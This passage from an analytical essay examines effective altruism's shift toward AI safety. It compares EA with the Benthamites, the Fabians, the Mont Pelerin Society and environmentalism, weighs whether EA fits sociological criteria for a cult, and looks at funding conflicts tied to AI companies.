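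These passages show that some influential people wanted newcomers to hear less about AI. They are weaker evidence for Gleiberman's larger claim that the founders saw poverty relief merely as a first step in converting recruits. Global health still received about half of the movement's money in 2025, which would be a lot to spend on a recruiting tool. She also calls people who joined for the public message "grassroots effective altruists" and places them at the edge of the movement, which makes it easier to conclude that the real movement cares about AI. Her list of EA-linked organisations is broad enough to include OpenAI and the maker of a note-taking app. She acknowledges that members disagree, and that those who chose AI sincerely believe it is the best way to help.

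*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three studies, on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. The AI study included 46 interviews between 2016 and 2021 with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits). Taillandier did 15 more interviews for the joint paper.

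The three researchers found an unresolved dispute among EAs. Some see philanthropy as many independent bets on radical breakthroughs, while others see it as experts guiding steady progress. Some interviewees also doubted the movement's methods. One said large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers", and another said the early advocates of each cause were all self-taught. This suggests that EAs can be candid in interviews. But the three studies began separately, with different questions, and most of the AI interviews took place before FTX collapsed.

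Michels's theory fits EA only in part. German Social Democrats paid dues and were supposed to control their officials, whereas EAs never elected CEA's leaders, who depend on a large donor. EAs who disagree with CEA can also act without it more easily, for example by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, than Social Democrats could act without their party, since none of them could pass a law alone.

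### Three movements that worked through elites

| Movement | Size | Who paid | Route to power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthamite radicals, Britain, 1820s–1840s | A few dozen writers, officials and MPs | Bentham and wealthy friends | Drafting laws and running inquiries | Faded as a group, but left its mark on government |
| Fabian Society, Britain, from 1884 | Under 3,000 before 1914 | Members and a bequest | Persuading politicians, then the Labour Party | Still exists, attached to Labour |
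| Mont Pelerin Society, from 1947 | About 40 at first, several hundred later | Business people and foundations | Universities, then think tanks | Still exists, and members advised governments |
| Effective altruism, from about 2009 | About 11,000 lifetime pledgers, tens of thousands of donors | A few technology fortunes and many small donors | Grants, careers and AI companies | Undecided |

The Benthamites were EA's closest intellectual ancestors. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by the total happiness they produced, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill recalled that his Utilitarian Society of the 1820s never reached ten members. Yet Edwin Chadwick, once Bentham's secretary, helped design the Poor Law of 1834 and campaigned for the Public Health Act of 1848. The Poor Law made workhouses harsh so that only desperate people would enter them, and the poor had no vote on it. Chadwick's career shows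 how much good or harm one well-placed reformer can do. The radicals in Parliament had lost their influence by the early 1840s. If EA dissolves into AI safety, it may also lose its influence as a movement, with former members using its methods in jobs no longer associated with it.

The Fabians were socialists who preferred persuasion to revolution and tried to spread their ideas in every party. A supporter left the society money, and Sidney Webb used much of it to found the London School of Economics in 1895. George Bernard Shaw, a fellow Fabian, complained that the money was meant for socialism. In 1931 the school hired Friedrich Hayek, who became one of socialism's most influential critics. EA's funders face the same risk with the AI safety groups they create, whose staff may come to pursue other goals.

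Hayek thought the socialists had won over intellectuals before politicians, and he followed their example. In 1947 he gathered defenders of free markets at a Swiss resort. On his advice, the businessman Antony Fisher founded a think tank, the Institute of Economic Affairs, in 1955. Governments turned to free-market ideas on a large scale only in the late 1970s, when inflation and unemployment had discredited the alternatives. AI safety has relied less on universities than Hayek's movement did. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers escaped academia's faults by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

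The Fabians and Hayek's society both survived without absorbing the institutions their members created. These precedents suggest that a small EA movement may continue beside a larger, separate AI safety field. They are weak evidence, though, because people tend to remember the movements that succeeded.

EAs have studied this history too. In 2016 Kerry Vaughan, then at CEA, wrote a forum post on what EAs could learn from Hayek's circle. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, also covered environmentalism, geriatric medicine and struggling fields such as cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. He found that obvious methods, such as conferences, fellowships and student clubs, often worked. Open Philanthropy has since funded all of these in AI safety. The Sentience Institute, a research group close to EA, studied the British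 campaign against slavery for lessons on animal farming. These researchers were mostly looking for useful tactics, so they had less reason to ask whether a movement like theirs ought to have so much influence.

### A movement with a mass following

About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act that December. Environmentalists also had rich patrons, including the Ford Foundation, which helped pay for lawyers, but politicians who ignored the movement risked losing votes as well as donations. It had so many supporters that no single philosophy could define it, and hunters, hippies and lawyers could all support goals such as clean rivers.

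AI safety grew in the opposite order. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned, argues that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety and anger into politics. EAs would be a small minority in such a coalition. Parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about their jobs would have no reason to learn about cause prioritisation, and AI safety would separate from EA without anyone deciding to separate them.

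### Is effective altruism a cult?

Many sociologists avoid the word "cult" because critics often use it as an insult. A group is not a cult just because it has money, recruits and great ambitions. The sociologist John Hannigan notes that scholars have applied the resource theory to both civil rights campaigners and new religious movements.

Janja Lalich, a sociologist who once belonged to a controlling political group, offers stricter criteria in *Bounded Choice* (2004). In the cults she studied, a charismatic leader held authority, a belief system promised members a transformed life or world, rules governed their conduct, and social pressure led them to police themselves.

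EA has no such leader. Members criticise MacAskill and Yudkowsky by name, and some have won prizes for attacking the movement's ideas. EA's rules are also weak, since nobody can enforce the giving pledge. CEA advises members to consult it before talking to journalists, which Gleiberman sees as control over EA's image. But her collection of more than 12,000 public texts shows how much members say without permission.

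The belief criterion fits some members, such as those who think their work may prevent extinction and so can justify almost any sacrifice for it. Members who give to malaria charities need not believe anything so dramatic. EA may also have ideas that insiders prefer not to advertise. The philosopher Sebo (2024) suggests that it is "partly esoteric", because people who want to do the most good often have to aim at a more immediate goal.

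The strongest part of the case is the kind of social pressure that the former president of Columbia's EA group described. In places such as Oxford and Berkeley, people can get their jobs, friends, housing and even therapy through the movement. Gleiberman describes a 17-year-old who, within about a year of joining, had received a $50,000 fellowship and a grant to leave school early and study at EA's offices in Oxford. A teenager in that position would have a lot to lose by changing their mind.

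EA as a whole is not a cult by Lalich's criteria, though a particular retreat or shared house could come closer. Researchers could learn more by asking former members what they lost by leaving, and comparing their answers with those of people who left churches or political parties.

### Where the comparisons fail

None of these movements had leading supporters who made fortunes from what they warned about. Mont Pelerin's business donors stood to gain from freer markets, but they did not warn the public that their own products might kill everyone. Anthropic's founders are doing something close to that, and the more their company is worth, the more money EA and AI safety may receive. McCarthy and Zald asked in an earlier essay whether the interests of people with money would shape movements. That question is harder to answer here, because the donors want the danger controlled but also own part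 of a company building the technology.

Physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned after 1945 for civilian control of nuclear energy, but they had been paid in salaries rather than shares. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, took more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010 before its new director refused further donations. AI safety groups could also refuse Anthropic's money, but they would still have friends and former colleagues running the company.

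AI safety may also have less time. Hayek's circle waited about thirty years for power, and the Fabians waited sixty for a Labour government with a majority. Both relied on teaching students who would later become ministers and professors, a strategy that would be too slow if AGI arrived in the 2030s.

The polio foundation knew when to look for a new goal because children stopped getting polio. Environmentalists could also measure the air and see that it was cleaner. AI safety organisations may never get such a clear signal.
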